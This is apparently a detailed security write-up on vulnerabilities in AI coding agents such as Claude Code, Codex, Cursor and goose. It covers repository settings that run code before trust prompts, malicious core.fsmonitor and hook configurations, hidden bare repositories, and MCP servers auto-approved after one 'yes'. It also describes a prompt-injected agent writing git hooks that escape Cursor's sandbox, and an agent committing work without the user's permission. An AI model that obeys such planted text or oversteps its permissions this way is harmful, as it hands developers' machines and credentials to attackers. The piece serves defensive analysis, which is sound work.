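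In April 2026 the same setting, `apiKeyHelper`, appeared in another vulnerability record, CVE-2026-35022. OSV's *Anthropic Claude Code & Agent SDK OS Command Injection via Authentication Helper* (2026) gives it a critical score of 9.3, on the grounds that Claude Code passes this setting and three similar ones for cloud logins to a shell without checking them. These settings exist to run commands, though, so checking their contents more strictly would achieve little if an attacker could still name any program. The risk depends on who can write the setting and whether the user has agreed to it. The score is for an attack that requires no action from the victim, which may be accurate for some automated systems, but a developer at a terminal has to open the hostile repository and, since version 2.0.71, also trust it.

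### Nothing before the answer

Apart from the rewritten warning, Anthropic's fixes all make Claude Code wait until the user has answered the trust prompt before it runs anything the repository controls or sends anything to an address set in the repository. Nizry likewise recommends that coding agents in general require explicit approval before running commands or loading dangerous settings.

A repository controls more than the agent's own settings. CVE-2025-65099 arose because Claude Code ran `yarn --version` at startup to check which version of the package manager Yarn was installed. GitLab's *Claude Code vulnerable to command execution prior to startup trust dialog* (2025) explains that Yarn reads the project's configuration even to report its version, and that the configuration can name plugins or a different copy of Yarn to run. A developer who inspected every file in `.claude` would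 therefore have missed the attack, which worked only on machines with Yarn 3.0 or above. The CVE Program (2025) lists version 1.0.39 as the fix, so Anthropic had closed this vulnerability before it changed the warning about hooks, although the advisory appeared only in November 2025. Nizry found a similar weakness in the git commands that Claude Code ran before the trust prompt.

For this reason, Armor1's *What "Code That Runs Before You Click Trust" Means* treats every operation a coding tool performs before the user confirms trust as a possible vulnerability of this kind. That is a better starting point than a list of dangerous settings, because whoever wrote the Yarn check presumably had no reason to put a version number on such a list.

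A repository also must not be able to control whether the trust prompt appears. OSV's *Claude Code has a Workspace Trust Dialog Bypass via Repo-Controlled Settings File* describes CVE-2026-33068, a flaw in which a project setting made Claude Code skip the prompt.

Settings that only make a session stricter don't need to wait for the user's agreement. These include rules that forbid an action and `disabledMcpjsonServers`, which rejects MCP servers by name. According to Anthropic, a rejection applies even when it comes from the repository.

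The harder cases are files that belong to the user but are stored in the project folder. Claude Code saves a developer's standing approvals in `.claude/settings.local.json`. According to its documentation, it applies the allow rules there without waiting for the user to trust the folder, as long as git doesn't track the file. This is sensible for a clone, which contains only tracked files, so any untracked file must have been created on the developer's machine. But a zip of somebody's whole working folder can contain untracked files, so the test is weak for archives unless Claude Code makes some further check.

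In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was still changing Claude Code so that more steps ran only after the trust prompt. Since 30 October, according to the release notes, the review command `/ultrareview` has checked that the user trusts the folder before it runs git. The version of the command that users launch from the shell already did so. A week later, Anthropic added a separate trust prompt for when a user adds a second folder to a session. Claude Code now waits for the answer before it registers any plugin marketplaces (catalogues from which it installs plugins) declared in that folder's settings. Anthropic lists these as ordinary changes, and it isn't clear that anyone could have exploited the old behaviour. But Anthropic's developers could make the same ordering mistake whenever they add a command or a new way to open a folder.

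The rule also stops applying once the user agrees to trust the folder. In both startup attacks that Datadog Security Labs demonstrated, the repository's code ran only after the user had done so, so neither attack broke the rule.

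## The .git/config flaws in seven coding agents

Until November 2025, Claude Code ran `git status` when started in a folder, before the user had answered the trust prompt. Git then ran whatever program the `core.fsmonitor` setting in the folder's `.git/config` specified. By September 2026, Manifold Security had found flaws of this kind in seven coding agents.

The attack works only if the repository reaches the victim as files with its `.git` folder already inside, so an ordinary clone is not enough. *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), reports that every demonstration in Manifold's post used a zip file.

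### A setting that makes git faster

To run `git status`, git must find out which files have changed, and checking every file is slow in a very large project. In git 2.16 (January 2018) and later, developers can set `core.fsmonitor` to the name of a helper program that tracks changes. Git gives the helper a time, and the helper lists the files that may have changed since then, so git can skip the rest. justinsteven mentions that Dropbox uses the setting to speed up work on a huge repository.

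Git starts the helper whenever it refreshes its index, the list of project files that it compares with the disk. `git status` and `git diff` do this, and justinsteven also triggered the helper with `git add`, `git commit` and `git checkout`. Git doesn't check that the helper is a file monitor. If the helper fails, git examines all the files itself and still prints a correct status, so the victim may not notice.

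justinsteven considered this setting more useful to an attacker than git hooks. A hook waits for one particular event and may need an executable file, whereas `core.fsmonitor` needs only a line of configuration and one of several everyday git commands.

Coding agents run git themselves when they check the project in the background. The model isn't involved in this call, so no approval prompt appears. Even a prompt might not help much, because it would show only `git status` and not the command in the configuration file.

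The helper program runs outside the sandbox for a similar reason. In OpenAI's Codex, the sandbox covered commands that the agent ran for the model but not the helper, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026). The agent's own code called git directly, so the helper ran with all the developer's permissions. If the model had requested `git status` inside a sandbox that also covers child processes, the helper would have been sandboxed too.

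### Editors with the same flaw

Thomas Chauchefoin and Paul Gerste of Sonar found this use of `core.fsmonitor` in 2021, independently of justinsteven, and git's security team put them in touch. Sonar recorded the programs that VS Code started and saw that it ran several git commands, including `git status`, before the trust prompt appeared. VS Code's built-in git extension was marked as safe for untrusted folders, so the editor ran it there. Microsoft fixed this flaw, CVE-2021-43891, by enabling the extension only in trusted folders.

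JetBrains (2022) uses CVE-2022-24345 for a flaw that runs code when a project is opened, and CVE-2022-24346 for a problem with right-to-left text characters. But Sonar gives the second number for the matching JetBrains flaw, and later accounts have repeated it.

Command-line shells were also exposed, because many developers set theirs to show the state of the current repository. In Sonar's demonstration, a developer unpacked an archive and moved into the new folder, and the shell's call to git opened a calculator. The developers of the fish shell fixed this in March 2022 by overriding the dangerous setting, `core.fsmonitor`, each time fish called git. VS Code's fix instead delayed running git until the user agreed. Makers of coding agents have since used both approaches.

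### Why git still runs the program

Git's developers had discussed hostile archives years earlier. In a 2017 thread on their mailing list, *Security of .git/config and .git/hooks*, one of them imagined sending a zipped repository to a git expert and asking for help recovering data, and proposed that git accept only a list of safe settings from `.git/config`. Someone objected, in a reply that justinsteven quotes, that so many settings can run commands that anyone labelling them one by one would probably miss some, and that disallowing them by default would take features away from many people.

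The same view prevailed in 2022. In a mailing-list discussion that May, Bjarmason replied to a message that called running external code "a key extensibility feature" and listed `core.fsmonitor` first among the settings that do so. The security team told justinsteven that any new protection would have to come from public discussion.

Git's developers do change git when a hostile configuration can reach people who never chose to open the repository. GitHub's *Git security vulnerability announced* (2022) describes such a case, CVE-2022-24765. On a shared Windows computer, an attacker could create `C:\.git\config`, and git would apply that file's settings whenever someone ran a git command outside a repository. The fix introduced git's ownership check, which a repository unpacked from an archive passes.

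The hidden bare repository was another such case, because it survives a clone. Choo (2022) brought justinsteven's findings to the mailing list in April, in *Bare repositories in the working tree are a security risk*, and Git released the `safe.bareRepository` setting in October. Git ignores this setting if it comes from the repository itself because, according to Git's *Documentation*, an attacker can fairly easily control a repository's local configuration. Git still accepts `core.fsmonitor` from that same configuration, so each program that calls git has to protect itself.

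### Claude Code's repeated fixes

Nizry found the `git status` call by logging the files that Claude Code opened and the commands it ran before the trust prompt. Version 2.0.34, released on 5 November 2025, no longer made that call before the user agreed. But version 2.0.50 still ran five other git commands before that point, including one that listed branches checked out in separate folders and one that searched up to 1,000 commits for recently modified files.

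Nizry then looked for a setting that would make one of these commands run a program. The obvious candidates failed. Git can open long output in a viewer named in the configuration, but only when it writes to a terminal, and Claude Code captured the output in memory. Git can also use an external program to compare files, but `git log` does so only on request, and Claude Code requested only file names.

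The attack that worked used signature checking. Developers can sign their commits, and the setting `log.showSignature` makes `git log` verify each signature using the program named in `gpg.program`. With both settings in `.git/config`, Claude Code started the attacker's program when it searched through the commits. The project needed at least one signed commit, which an attacker could get by copying a public project. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.0.71.

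Someone who checked version 2.0.50 only for `core.fsmonitor` could have concluded that the problem was gone. The remaining commands looked even more harmless than `git status`, and Nizry needed several attempts to find a setting that worked with them.

The original problem then came back. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports that Manifold found it in version 2.1.193, released on 25 June 2026. Manifold told Anthropic the next day. Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate of one it had received the same day, and fixed the flaw in 2.1.196.

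It isn't clear why the behaviour returned. paddo read the changelog entries for 2.0.34, 2.1.196 and every later version up to early September, and found no mention of git, `core.fsmonitor` or the trust prompt. Customers who followed only the changelog would not have learned that the flaw had existed, been fixed and returned.

In July, Manifold reported another route, through `claude ultrareview`, a paid command that sends code to a review service. Anthropic had added the command in version 2.1.111, after fixing the flaws Nizry found. The command called git before the trust prompt appeared. It removed some dangerous settings from the call but missed one, which Manifold has not named. Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate of an internal ticket, and the attack still worked in version 2.1.252 on 1 September. By 30 October the command had a trust check, which should close the route for people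 who have not trusted the folder. The unnamed setting may still work for those who have.

### GitSpawn: eight findings

Francisco Rosales of Manifold published the research under the name GitSpawn on 1 September 2026. It covered eight findings in seven command-line agents: two in Claude Code and one each in Codex, Cursor, goose, Hermes Agent, Alibaba's Qwen Code and xAI's Grok Build. Four were still unpatched when Manifold retested them that day.

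The table combines The Hacker News' list with the Codex and goose vulnerability records, paddo's account of Cursor, and Anthropic's later release notes. It also includes the desktop version of Codex, which OpenAI's record covers. "Confirmed" means Manifold tested that version, so other versions may have the flaw too.

| Agent | When the attacker's program ran | Affected versions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
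| Claude Code, at startup | Before the user accepted the trust prompt | Confirmed in 2.1.193 | Fixed by 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code, `claude ultrareview` | Before the trust prompt appeared | Confirmed in 2.1.252 | Unpatched on 1 September 2026; checks for trust by 30 October |
| Codex CLI | While Codex gathered information about the repository | 0.102.0 to 0.130.0 | Fixed in 0.131.0 |
| Codex Desktop | While Codex gathered information about the repository | Before 26.519.22136 (macOS) and 26.519.21041 (Windows) | Fixed in those versions |
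| Cursor | When the folder opened | No advisory that paddo could find | Patched by 1 September 2026 |
| goose | During `goose review`, before any contact with the model | All before 1.44.0 | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
| Grok Build | At the first keystroke | Confirmed in 0.2.93 and 1.0.13 | Unpatched on 1 September 2026 |
| Hermes Agent | Before the user accepted the trust prompt | Confirmed in 0.18.2 and 0.21.0 | Unpatched on 1 September 2026 |
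| Qwen Code | Before the user had logged in | Confirmed in 0.19.6 and 0.22.3 | Unpatched on 1 September 2026 |

The Microsoft Store edition of Codex Desktop uses separate version numbers, and its fixed version is 26.519.2081.0. OpenAI had already released the fix when some press coverage listed Codex among the agents that attackers could still exploit.

Vendors closed five of the eight reports as duplicates, according to paddo. Several researchers had evidently found the same flaws independently, so attackers probably could have too. In xAI's case, the earlier report dated from 1 July, and the company had closed it as "informative", a label bug bounty programmes use for reports they don't treat as vulnerabilities to fix. Alibaba accepted the report about Qwen Code in July but had not fixed the flaw by September. Manifold contacted the makers of Hermes Agent six times through five channels,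 but they never assessed the report. The flaw still received the identifier CVE-2026-71963.

There is little evidence that anyone has used the flaws in real attacks. For the Codex flaw, OpenCVE lists a published demonstration but no known exploitation, and puts the estimated chance of exploitation below 1 per cent. This is probably partly because an attacker has to deliver an archive, but a consultant who regularly receives project folders from clients is more exposed than the estimate suggests.

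### goose and Codex

A user could trigger the goose flaw, CVE-2026-72718, just by running `goose review` in a malicious repository. The command asks the model to review uncommitted changes. To collect them, goose ran `git diff`, which started the program named in `core.fsmonitor`. This happened before goose contacted the model and without any trust or approval prompt, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-72718* (2026). The program could also read the keys for the user's model provider from its environment. The record, published on 10 August 2026, gives a severity of 7.0.

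goose's developers already used git's option for overriding a setting on a single call. They passed it to control how git prints unusual file names, a matter of display. Adding an override for `core.fsmonitor` to the same command would have blocked the attack.

OpenAI published three records on the day of Manifold's disclosure and credited the flaws to three unrelated research groups. CVE-2026-19592 covers `core.fsmonitor` in both the command-line and desktop versions of Codex. CVE-2026-19590 covers `core.hooksPath`, which sets the folder where git looks for hooks. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-19590*, Codex Desktop's automatic git commands could run a hook from a folder the attacker chose.

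The third record describes a less familiar attack that uses git filters, which are programs that convert files. The `attr.tree` setting tells git where to find the rules for which files to filter. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026) explains that an attacker could combine `attr.tree` with a filter in `.git/config`, and Codex Desktop would run the filter when it checked the folder's status. Blocking `core.fsmonitor` would not have prevented the attack.

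OpenCVE lists a severity score of 7.3 for the `core.fsmonitor` flaw and 9.8 for the filter flaw, even though both give the attacker the user's full permissions and both require the victim to open a folder the attacker prepared. Under CVSS 3.1, a flaw can score 9.8 only if the victim doesn't have to do anything, so the 9.8 looks too high.

### The three-way test

Much of the advice about hostile git configuration mentions `safe.bareRepository`. grith's *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents* tested whether this setting would stop the GitSpawn attack. grith has an interest in showing that other defences fail, because it sells a competing one, a program that supervises an agent and every process it starts.

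grith ran the test on 9 September 2026 with git 2.43.0 on Ubuntu. It prepared a folder containing a `.git` folder, as if extracted from an archive, and set `core.fsmonitor` to a harmless command that created a marker file. It then ran `git status` in three ways and checked for the file each time.

| How grith ran `git status` | Did the planted command run? |
|---|---|
| With git's normal settings | Yes |
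| With `safe.bareRepository` set to "explicit" | Yes |
| With `core.fsmonitor` set to an empty value for that call | No |

Git's documentation recommends `safe.bareRepository` as protection against cloned projects that contain a bare repository. The second result occurred because the folder in grith's test was an ordinary repository, so the setting didn't apply. When grith moved the same trap into a hidden bare repository, the setting worked and git stopped.

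Setting `core.fsmonitor` to an empty value on the command line works because command-line options override the repository's configuration. Git then has no helper to start and checks the files itself. This is slower, which matters mainly in very large repositories.

A similar comparison that paddo ran a few days earlier supports grith's results. The planted script ran under a plain `git status` but not when the call set `core.fsmonitor` to "false". The script also did not run when paddo tested Claude Code 2.1.259 in headless mode.

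Some of grith's other claims go further than its evidence. It says that Claude Code blanks `core.fsmonitor` on every git call, because it found the text of that override in the program file of versions 2.1.263 to 2.1.266, along with overrides for hooks and bare repositories. A text search can show that the overrides exist, but not that every git call uses them. grith also says the overrides were added after version 2.1.252, because the `ultrareview` attack still worked in that version. But that attack used a different setting, and Anthropic had closed the `core.fsmonitor` route by 2.1.196.

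The same search found neither `core.fsmonitor` nor `safe.bareRepository` in Codex 0.153.4. grith rightly warns that this does not show Codex was undefended, since OpenAI had fixed the flaw in Codex in version 0.131.0. grith also reports that its own product stopped a planted program from changing files in the folder that holds a user's login keys, and paused the program when it tried to read a decoy key. grith tested this only with Claude Code but presents the result as holding for all the agents.

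### One call or every call

Fixing only the git call that a researcher reported leaves the others unchanged. Anthropic did this in version 2.0.34, and Nizry found another route within a few releases. New features that use git can also reintroduce the problem, as `ultrareview` did.

Overriding the settings on every git call is more reliable, provided that developers don't have to remember to do it. They can send all git commands through one shared function, or set the override in environment variables that every git process inherits. GitHub chose environment variables for its agent, Copilot CLI, after researchers found that a hidden bare repository could use `core.fsmonitor` to run code. This flaw, CVE-2026-45033, did work through a clone. Corgea's *GitHub Copilot CLI* explains that these variables take precedence over every configuration file, and advises users to install version 1.0.43 or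 later. But the fix it describes sets only `safe.bareRepository`, and grith's test showed that this setting doesn't protect against an ordinary `.git/config` from an archive.

An override also protects only against the settings on the developers' list. According to the Copilot CLI advisory, more than fifteen settings are similar to `core.fsmonitor`, and the signature and filter attacks used ones that are easy to overlook. Developers also have to update the list as Git adds settings. A list written before April 2026 would not have included the settings for defining hooks introduced in Git 2.54. Sonar warned in 2022 that a list of safe settings would be very hard to draw up, and recommended that tools not run git without the user's consent.

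Developers who wait for consent don't need a list, but they still have to delay every git call until the user consents. The Zed editor had a trust mechanism, but before version 0.227.1 it ran the program named in `core.fsmonitor` even when the user opened the folder in untrusted mode, according to Vulners' *CVE-2026-44465*.

The configuration also still takes effect once the user has consented. Cobalt's *Red Team Technique* (2025) demonstrates the attack in up-to-date versions of VS Code and Cursor, and notes that the program runs silently in a trusted folder. A developer might trust a client's project so they can use the agent on it, without meaning to let git start a program from it.

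An agent therefore needs both protections. Waiting to run git until the user trusts the repository protects against settings the agent's developers have overlooked, but only until the user agrees. The overrides still block the known settings after that, and also help if a new feature calls git before the user has agreed. Few users would lose anything, because an agent rarely needs a repository's own file monitor to check which branch it is on.

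Users can't get the same protection by changing their own git settings, because a repository's value takes precedence over the global one, as Sonar explains. Cobalt recommends setting `core.fsmonitor` to "false" in the user's global configuration, and AI-generated advice on OpenCVE's page includes a similar command, but a hostile `.git/config` would override that setting. Manifold, quoted by Expert Insights, advises reading `.git/config` before starting an agent in any repository that arrived as files, and assuming that any program named there can run.

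## Cursor and git hooks hidden in a repository

The `.git/config` attacks need an archive because cloning does not copy the sender's `.git` folder. An ordinary clone was enough for one form of CVE-2026-26268, a flaw that Cursor fixed in version 2.5 in February 2026. In this form, which the security company Novee described on 28 April, the cloned project contained a hidden bare repository with a git hook inside, and Cursor's agent triggered the hook during routine git operations. Cursor's February advisory for the same CVE instead describes an agent manipulated by malicious text into writing to git's settings.

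### How a clone can deliver a hook

Git recognises a repository by its contents, mainly a `HEAD` file and folders named `objects` and `refs`. A git command searches upwards from the current folder. At each level, it looks for a `.git` folder, then checks whether the folder it is searching is itself a bare repository. If an attacker has committed a bare repository in a subfolder, a git command run there finds that repository, with its configuration and hooks, before it reaches the project's own `.git` folder.

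During the clone, git copies these files like any others in the project. It also records which committed files are executable, so on Mac and Linux the hook is ready to run. The hook does nothing until a person or program runs the right git command from inside that subfolder. Git would normally refuse the command there because a bare repository has no working files, but the attacker's configuration can name a folder for git to use as the working files.

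Bugs in git have occasionally let a clone activate a hook directly. Two recent ones involved submodules, the nested repositories that a recursive clone also fetches. In CVE-2026-111760, an extremely long path passed git's safety check, but git then wrote it to disk under a shorter name, which the attacker could set to `.git`. According to The Hacker News' *Git Patches Flaw That Lets Malicious Repositories Execute Code During Recursive Clones* (2026), this let an attacker link a submodule to a folder of malicious hooks. Git 2.56.1 (November 2026) and updates to the 2.50 to 2.55 series fixed the bug. GitHub's blog explained that an earlier flaw, CVE-2025-48384, arose because git dropped an invisible character from the end of a submodule's path and put the files in the wrong place. Updating git fixes both bugs, but it doesn't stop git from using a hidden bare repository.

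### How the agent sets off the hook

In Novee's attack, Cursor's agent runs `git checkout` while doing a routine task for the user, according to HEAL Security's *Cursor AI Coding Agent Vulnerability Allow Attackers to Execute Code*. The hook then runs without a warning or an approval prompt. The agent is also following the project's Cursor Rules, an instruction file that the attacker controls. Those instructions probably send the agent into the hidden repository, since a checkout at the top of the project would use the harmless repository there. Instructions to work in a particular subfolder would look normal in a large project.

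HEAL Security and Hackread's *Cursor AI IDE Vulnerability Allows Code Execution Via Hidden Git Hooks* both report that the checkout triggered a pre-commit hook. According to git's documentation, that hook runs before a commit, while a checkout triggers a post-checkout hook. Perhaps the agent also made a commit, or the demonstration used a different hook. The discrepancy makes little difference to the attack, because an attacker can include both hooks.

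The attack worked only if the programmer cloned the project and gave the agent a task, and the agent then ran a suitable git command in the right folder. Hackread also says that cloning the project was enough for an attacker to take over the computer, which overstates the danger. The `core.fsmonitor` attacks were more reliable because many of the agents ran `git status` at startup without being asked.

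In CSO Online's *Critical Cursor bug could turn routine Git into RCE* (2026), Levkovich, the Novee researcher who led the work, attributes the flaw to an interaction between git features rather than to Cursor's core product. The interaction becomes exploitable once an agent runs git on its own in a repository it doesn't control. It was already well documented, and justinsteven had described hidden bare repositories four years earlier. Programs had also been running git automatically for years, but an editor or shell prompt mostly runs a few fixed commands, such as `git status`, in the folder the user has opened, and those commands don't trigger checkout or commit hooks.

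An agent chooses which git command to run and in which folder. To carry out the developer's request, it may switch branches in a subfolder the developer has never looked at. Levkovich points out that attacks on developers' machines used to require the victim to do something deliberate, such as open a malicious file or click a link. Cloning a project and asking an agent to work on it are also deliberate, but they are a normal part of the job, and the developer never separately decides to run the git command.

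Cursor didn't always show an approval prompt before running git commands. In November 2025, a user of version 2.0.69 complained in *Cursor Able to git commit with out user permission in sandbox mode* (2025) that the agent sometimes committed its work without being asked. According to the reply on Cursor's forum, this was a known issue in sandbox mode, where git commands bypassed the list of commands allowed to run without approval.

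### A hook that the agent writes itself

MITRE's *Cursor sandbox escape via Git hooks* (2026), the official CVE record, gives Cursor's account of the attack. An attacker gets the model to read hostile text, and the model follows the instructions in it and changes the project's git settings, for instance by adding a hook. Cursor's sandbox should have prevented that change. The next git command that triggers the hook, which could be the developer's own commit in a terminal hours later, runs the attacker's code outside the sandbox.

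This was a serious gap because Cursor built the sandbox partly in response to approval fatigue. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland write in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that this fatigue gets worse when people run several agents at once. If the sandbox replaces approval prompts, it also has to stop the agent from writing a file that another program will run later.

| | Cursor's advisory | Novee's account |
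|---|---|---|
| What the attacker supplies | Text that the model reads, from any source | A repository that the developer clones |
| What the agent does | Writes to git's settings | Runs git inside the hidden repository |
| Where the hook is | In the project's own `.git` folder | In a bare repository in a subfolder |
| When the hook runs | At the next git command that triggers it, whoever runs it | During the agent's own git command |

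The term "sandbox escape" fits only the first attack well. In the second, the agent's git command starts the hook as a child process, so a sandbox around that command should also restrict the hook. Novee's hook could do the most damage if the agent ran git outside the sandbox or the user had no sandbox.

Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-8013 · Cursor · Cursor* (2026) describes both attacks in a single entry for CVE-2026-26268. The entry names Daniel Teixeira, not Levkovich or Novee, so different people may have reported the two attacks. In both, git runs a hook that the attacker wrote. But they need separate defenses, because preventing the agent from writing hooks would not stop a hook that is already in the repository, and refusing hidden repositories would not stop the agent from writing one.

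It is hard to tell exactly what Cursor version 2.5 fixed. Hackread reports that Novee worked with Cursor on a fix, completed in February, and CSO Online also lists version 2.5 as patched. But the CVE record describes only a fix for writes to git's settings. Cursor's release notes, *Plugins, Sandbox Access Controls, and Async Subagents*, cover new network and file controls for the sandbox but mention neither attack. During the ten weeks between the advisory and Novee's post, a security team relying on the official description had no reason to search its projects for hidden bare repositories.

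### Why the scores range from 8.0 to 9.9

Cursor and the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rate the flaw's potential damage the same but differ on how hard it is to exploit. GCVE's *Cursor sandbox escape via Git hooks* (2026), an entry in another vulnerability catalogue, lists both sets of CVSS 3.1 ratings.

| | Cursor | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the attack | High | Low |
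| Access the attacker needs beforehand | High | Low |
| Action needed from the victim | None | None |
| Damage to secrecy, integrity and availability | High | High |
| Subscore for ease of attack | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Subscore for impact | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Total | 8.0 | 9.9 |

For a flaw whose damage can spread beyond the vulnerable program, the formula adds the two subscores, multiplies the sum by 1.08 and rounds up. Cursor's ratings give 7.94, which rounds up to 8.0. The original CVE record lists 8.1 for the same ratings, apparently by mistake, and some press reports repeated that figure. Cursor contested the NVD's score, according to CSO Online.

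Neither set of ratings fits Novee's attack well. Someone who publishes a hostile repository needs no prior access to the victim's machine, so even "low" overstates the privileges required. The attack also requires user interaction, because the victim has to clone the project and give the agent a task. If only those two ratings are corrected, the formula gives 8.3 if the attack counts as complex and 9.6 if it doesn't. "Complex" seems more accurate because the attacker depends on what a model decides to do. Cursor's total is then closer, though some of the ratings behind it are wrong.

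Nobody had reported a real attack by the time of either disclosure. CISA marked exploitation as "none" on 13 February, the day the record appeared, and CSO Online found no sign of attacks in April. By late October, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System put the chance of exploitation at 0.7 per cent, about average for the flaws it covers.

### Protections for each attack

| Protection | Against a hook the agent writes | Against a hook in a hidden bare repository |
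|---|---|---|
| Write protection for git's settings | Works | No effect, as the hook is already there |
| Disabling hooks on the agent's own git calls | Partial, as the developer's next commit still runs the hook | Works against hook scripts |
| Refusing hidden bare repositories | No effect, as the hook is in an ordinary `.git` folder | Works |

Cursor now has the first of these. As of November 2026, Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* lists `.git/hooks`, `.git/config` and `.git/info/attributes` among the paths that are write-protected regardless of the user's or the repository's sandbox settings. The filter attack on Codex Desktop shows why the attributes file needs protection. The agent can still make commits because git stores them elsewhere in the `.git` folder.

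Zed's default sandbox is stricter and blocks writing anywhere in `.git`. The agent can ask the user to lift other restrictions but not this one, because it could then write hooks that run outside the sandbox. Protecting a folder by name is incomplete, however, because git can keep the same data elsewhere. Zed warns that its own sandbox has this gap. According to Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI*, Pillar Security used alternative git data to bypass Cursor's path-based protection.

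Write protection can also interfere with ordinary work. Some everyday git commands, such as adding a remote server, need to change `.git/config`. In *Shell/terminal sandbox fails to start on WSL2*, a Cursor user running Linux inside Windows reported that every sandboxed command failed, even one that only printed a word, because the sandbox couldn't make `.git/hooks` read-only. The problem appeared only in chats started in Ask, the question-answering mode.

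An agent's developers can disable hooks by overriding `core.hooksPath` on every git call the agent makes, so that it points to a folder with no hooks. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-26268* suggests that users make the same change in their global git settings. The global setting stops a simple hook, but a hidden bare repository's own configuration can set `core.hooksPath` back to the attacker's folder.

The override also disables hooks that the team wants, such as the pre-commit hooks many teams use to check formatting or stop people committing passwords. A team could repeat these checks on its server, where the agent can't skip them, but by then a password would have left the developer's machine. `core.hooksPath` also covers only scripts in a folder, so overriding it probably doesn't affect the hooks that Git 2.54 lets people define in configuration. It doesn't affect `core.fsmonitor` either, which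 a hidden repository can also set.

Refusing hidden bare repositories avoids these gaps, because git then stops before it reads the hidden configuration or runs any hook. Users can turn this on with `safe.bareRepository`. A hidden repository can't override that setting, though it can override `core.hooksPath`. The change would affect few developers, because ordinary projects seldom contain bare repositories. The main exceptions are projects that test git tools, and their developers can still name such a repository explicitly when they run git.

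HEAL Security recommends checking a project for embedded bare repositories and unfamiliar Cursor Rules before letting the agent work on it. The first check is fairly easy to automate by searching for subfolders that contain `HEAD`, `objects` and `refs`. A person has to read the rules file, and the most suspicious thing in it may be an instruction to work in a particular folder.

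## TrustFall: what one "yes" allows

Anthropic fixed CVE-2025-59536 in September 2025 by making Claude Code wait for an answer to the trust prompt before starting a project's MCP servers. On 7 May 2026 the security firm Adversa AI published TrustFall, a study of what happens when the answer is "yes". It covered Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor's command-line agent and GitHub's Copilot CLI. In all four, pressing Enter at the trust prompt let the project's MCP servers start as ordinary processes with the developer's full permissions.

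### Four prompts compared

In Claude Code, the attack uses the same two files as CVE-2025-59536. `.mcp.json` defines a server, and `.claude/settings.json` approves it in advance. The attacker can give the server an ordinary name, such as "linter", the term for a tool that checks code for mistakes. The start command can contain the whole malicious program, so there may be no script file for a reviewer or scanner to find.

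The server starts before the model does anything, and it can keep a connection open to the attacker. The session opens as usual, and nothing on the screen shows that the server is running.

Adversa AI first tested Claude Code 2.1.129, then the other three agents after Anthropic rejected its report. The agents differed only in what they showed the user beforehand. The table gives Adversa's findings as of May 2026.

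| Agent | Does the prompt mention MCP? | Does it list the servers? | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes, by name | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Yes |

Gemini CLI's prompt is the most informative, but the attacker chooses the names it lists. A developer who sees "linter" learns that a program is about to start, but not what it will do. They would need to see the start command, and perhaps read the code it runs, to judge that.

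In the attack that Adversa AI tested, the developer clones the hostile repository and starts the coding agent there. SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Agents Could Fuel Next Supply Chain Crisis* makes the attack sound more automatic by describing Claude Code as finding and downloading the repository by itself. On build servers, however, Claude Code shows no trust prompt, so the servers defined in the project can start without anyone agreeing.

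### How Claude Code's question changed

Before version 2.1, released in early 2026, Claude Code's trust prompt warned that `.mcp.json` could execute code. The user could trust everything, trust the folder but leave its MCP servers off, or refuse.

The newer prompt reads "Quick safety check: Is this a project you created or one you trust?" It adds that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". It doesn't mention MCP, and users can no longer accept the folder without also accepting its MCP servers.

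Adversa AI says this prompt no longer mentions code execution, which is a little unfair because the word "execute" is there. But users can't tell from the wording that a program may start immediately, without another prompt. "Here" is also misleading, because an MCP server can read files far outside the project folder.

In August 2025, Anthropic had treated a similar problem as a vulnerability. Users couldn't tell that a "yes" would let agent hooks run, so Anthropic made the warning clearer. Only months later, version 2.1 removed a specific warning from the prompt.

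### Is "yes" consent to everything?

Anthropic reviewed the TrustFall report and declined it as outside its threat model, the set of attacks it tries to prevent. It considers the trust prompt the security boundary for all of a project's configuration, so a user who accepts the prompt has consented to everything in `.mcp.json` and `.claude/settings.json`, including the approval of the project's own servers. Anthropic fixed CVE-2025-59536 because that flaw let code run before the user answered the prompt, but it does not consider code that runs after the user accepts to be a bypass.

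This position is reasonable, partly because a single rule that nothing from the project may run before the user agrees is easy to explain and test. The broad meaning of "yes" also matches the danger, since a hostile project can run code through agent hooks or environment variables as well as MCP servers. A warning about MCP alone might make a project without servers look safe. Likewise, a hostile hook could still run if the user chose the old option to leave the servers off.

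Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there, but objects that users can't meaningfully agree to something the prompt doesn't describe. Someone who trusts a folder may well think they are vouching for the code inside it, but is less likely to think they are letting an unseen program read their login keys.

Claude Code's design supports this objection. It asks about a project's MCP servers separately from folder trust, unless a setting has already approved them. The documentation describes servers that remain "pending approval" until the user reviews them. This second question would be unnecessary if trusting the folder already meant agreeing to its servers. In TrustFall, the attacker answers the question in the repository's settings file. A developer who has seen it in other projects has good reason to expect it in this one.

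Anthropic could address the objection without changing the trust boundary by warning users in the prompt that programs chosen by the project may start immediately, with the user's full permissions and without further questions. This warning would cover hooks, servers and altered environment variables, and Anthropic would not need to update it each time someone found another way to start programs.

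Better wording might not change many answers, though. SecurityWeek compares the prompt to a browser security warning, which almost everyone clicks through. Preselecting "no" would at least protect people who press Enter out of habit.

### The setting with a red warning

The second part of the dispute concerns `bypassPermissions`, Claude Code's auto-approve mode. When Adversa AI tested a project whose settings requested this mode, Claude Code showed a red warning after the trust prompt, with "No, exit" preselected. It showed no such warning when the settings approved the project's own MCP servers.

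Adversa AI argues that Claude Code therefore gives the stronger warning for the less dangerous setting. In auto-approve mode, the model must still take a harmful action before any damage is done, whereas a hostile server is the attacker's own program and runs at startup. Anthropic replied that the two settings affect different parts of the product. It called the red warning an extra layer of defence for one part and denied that its absence left a gap in the other.

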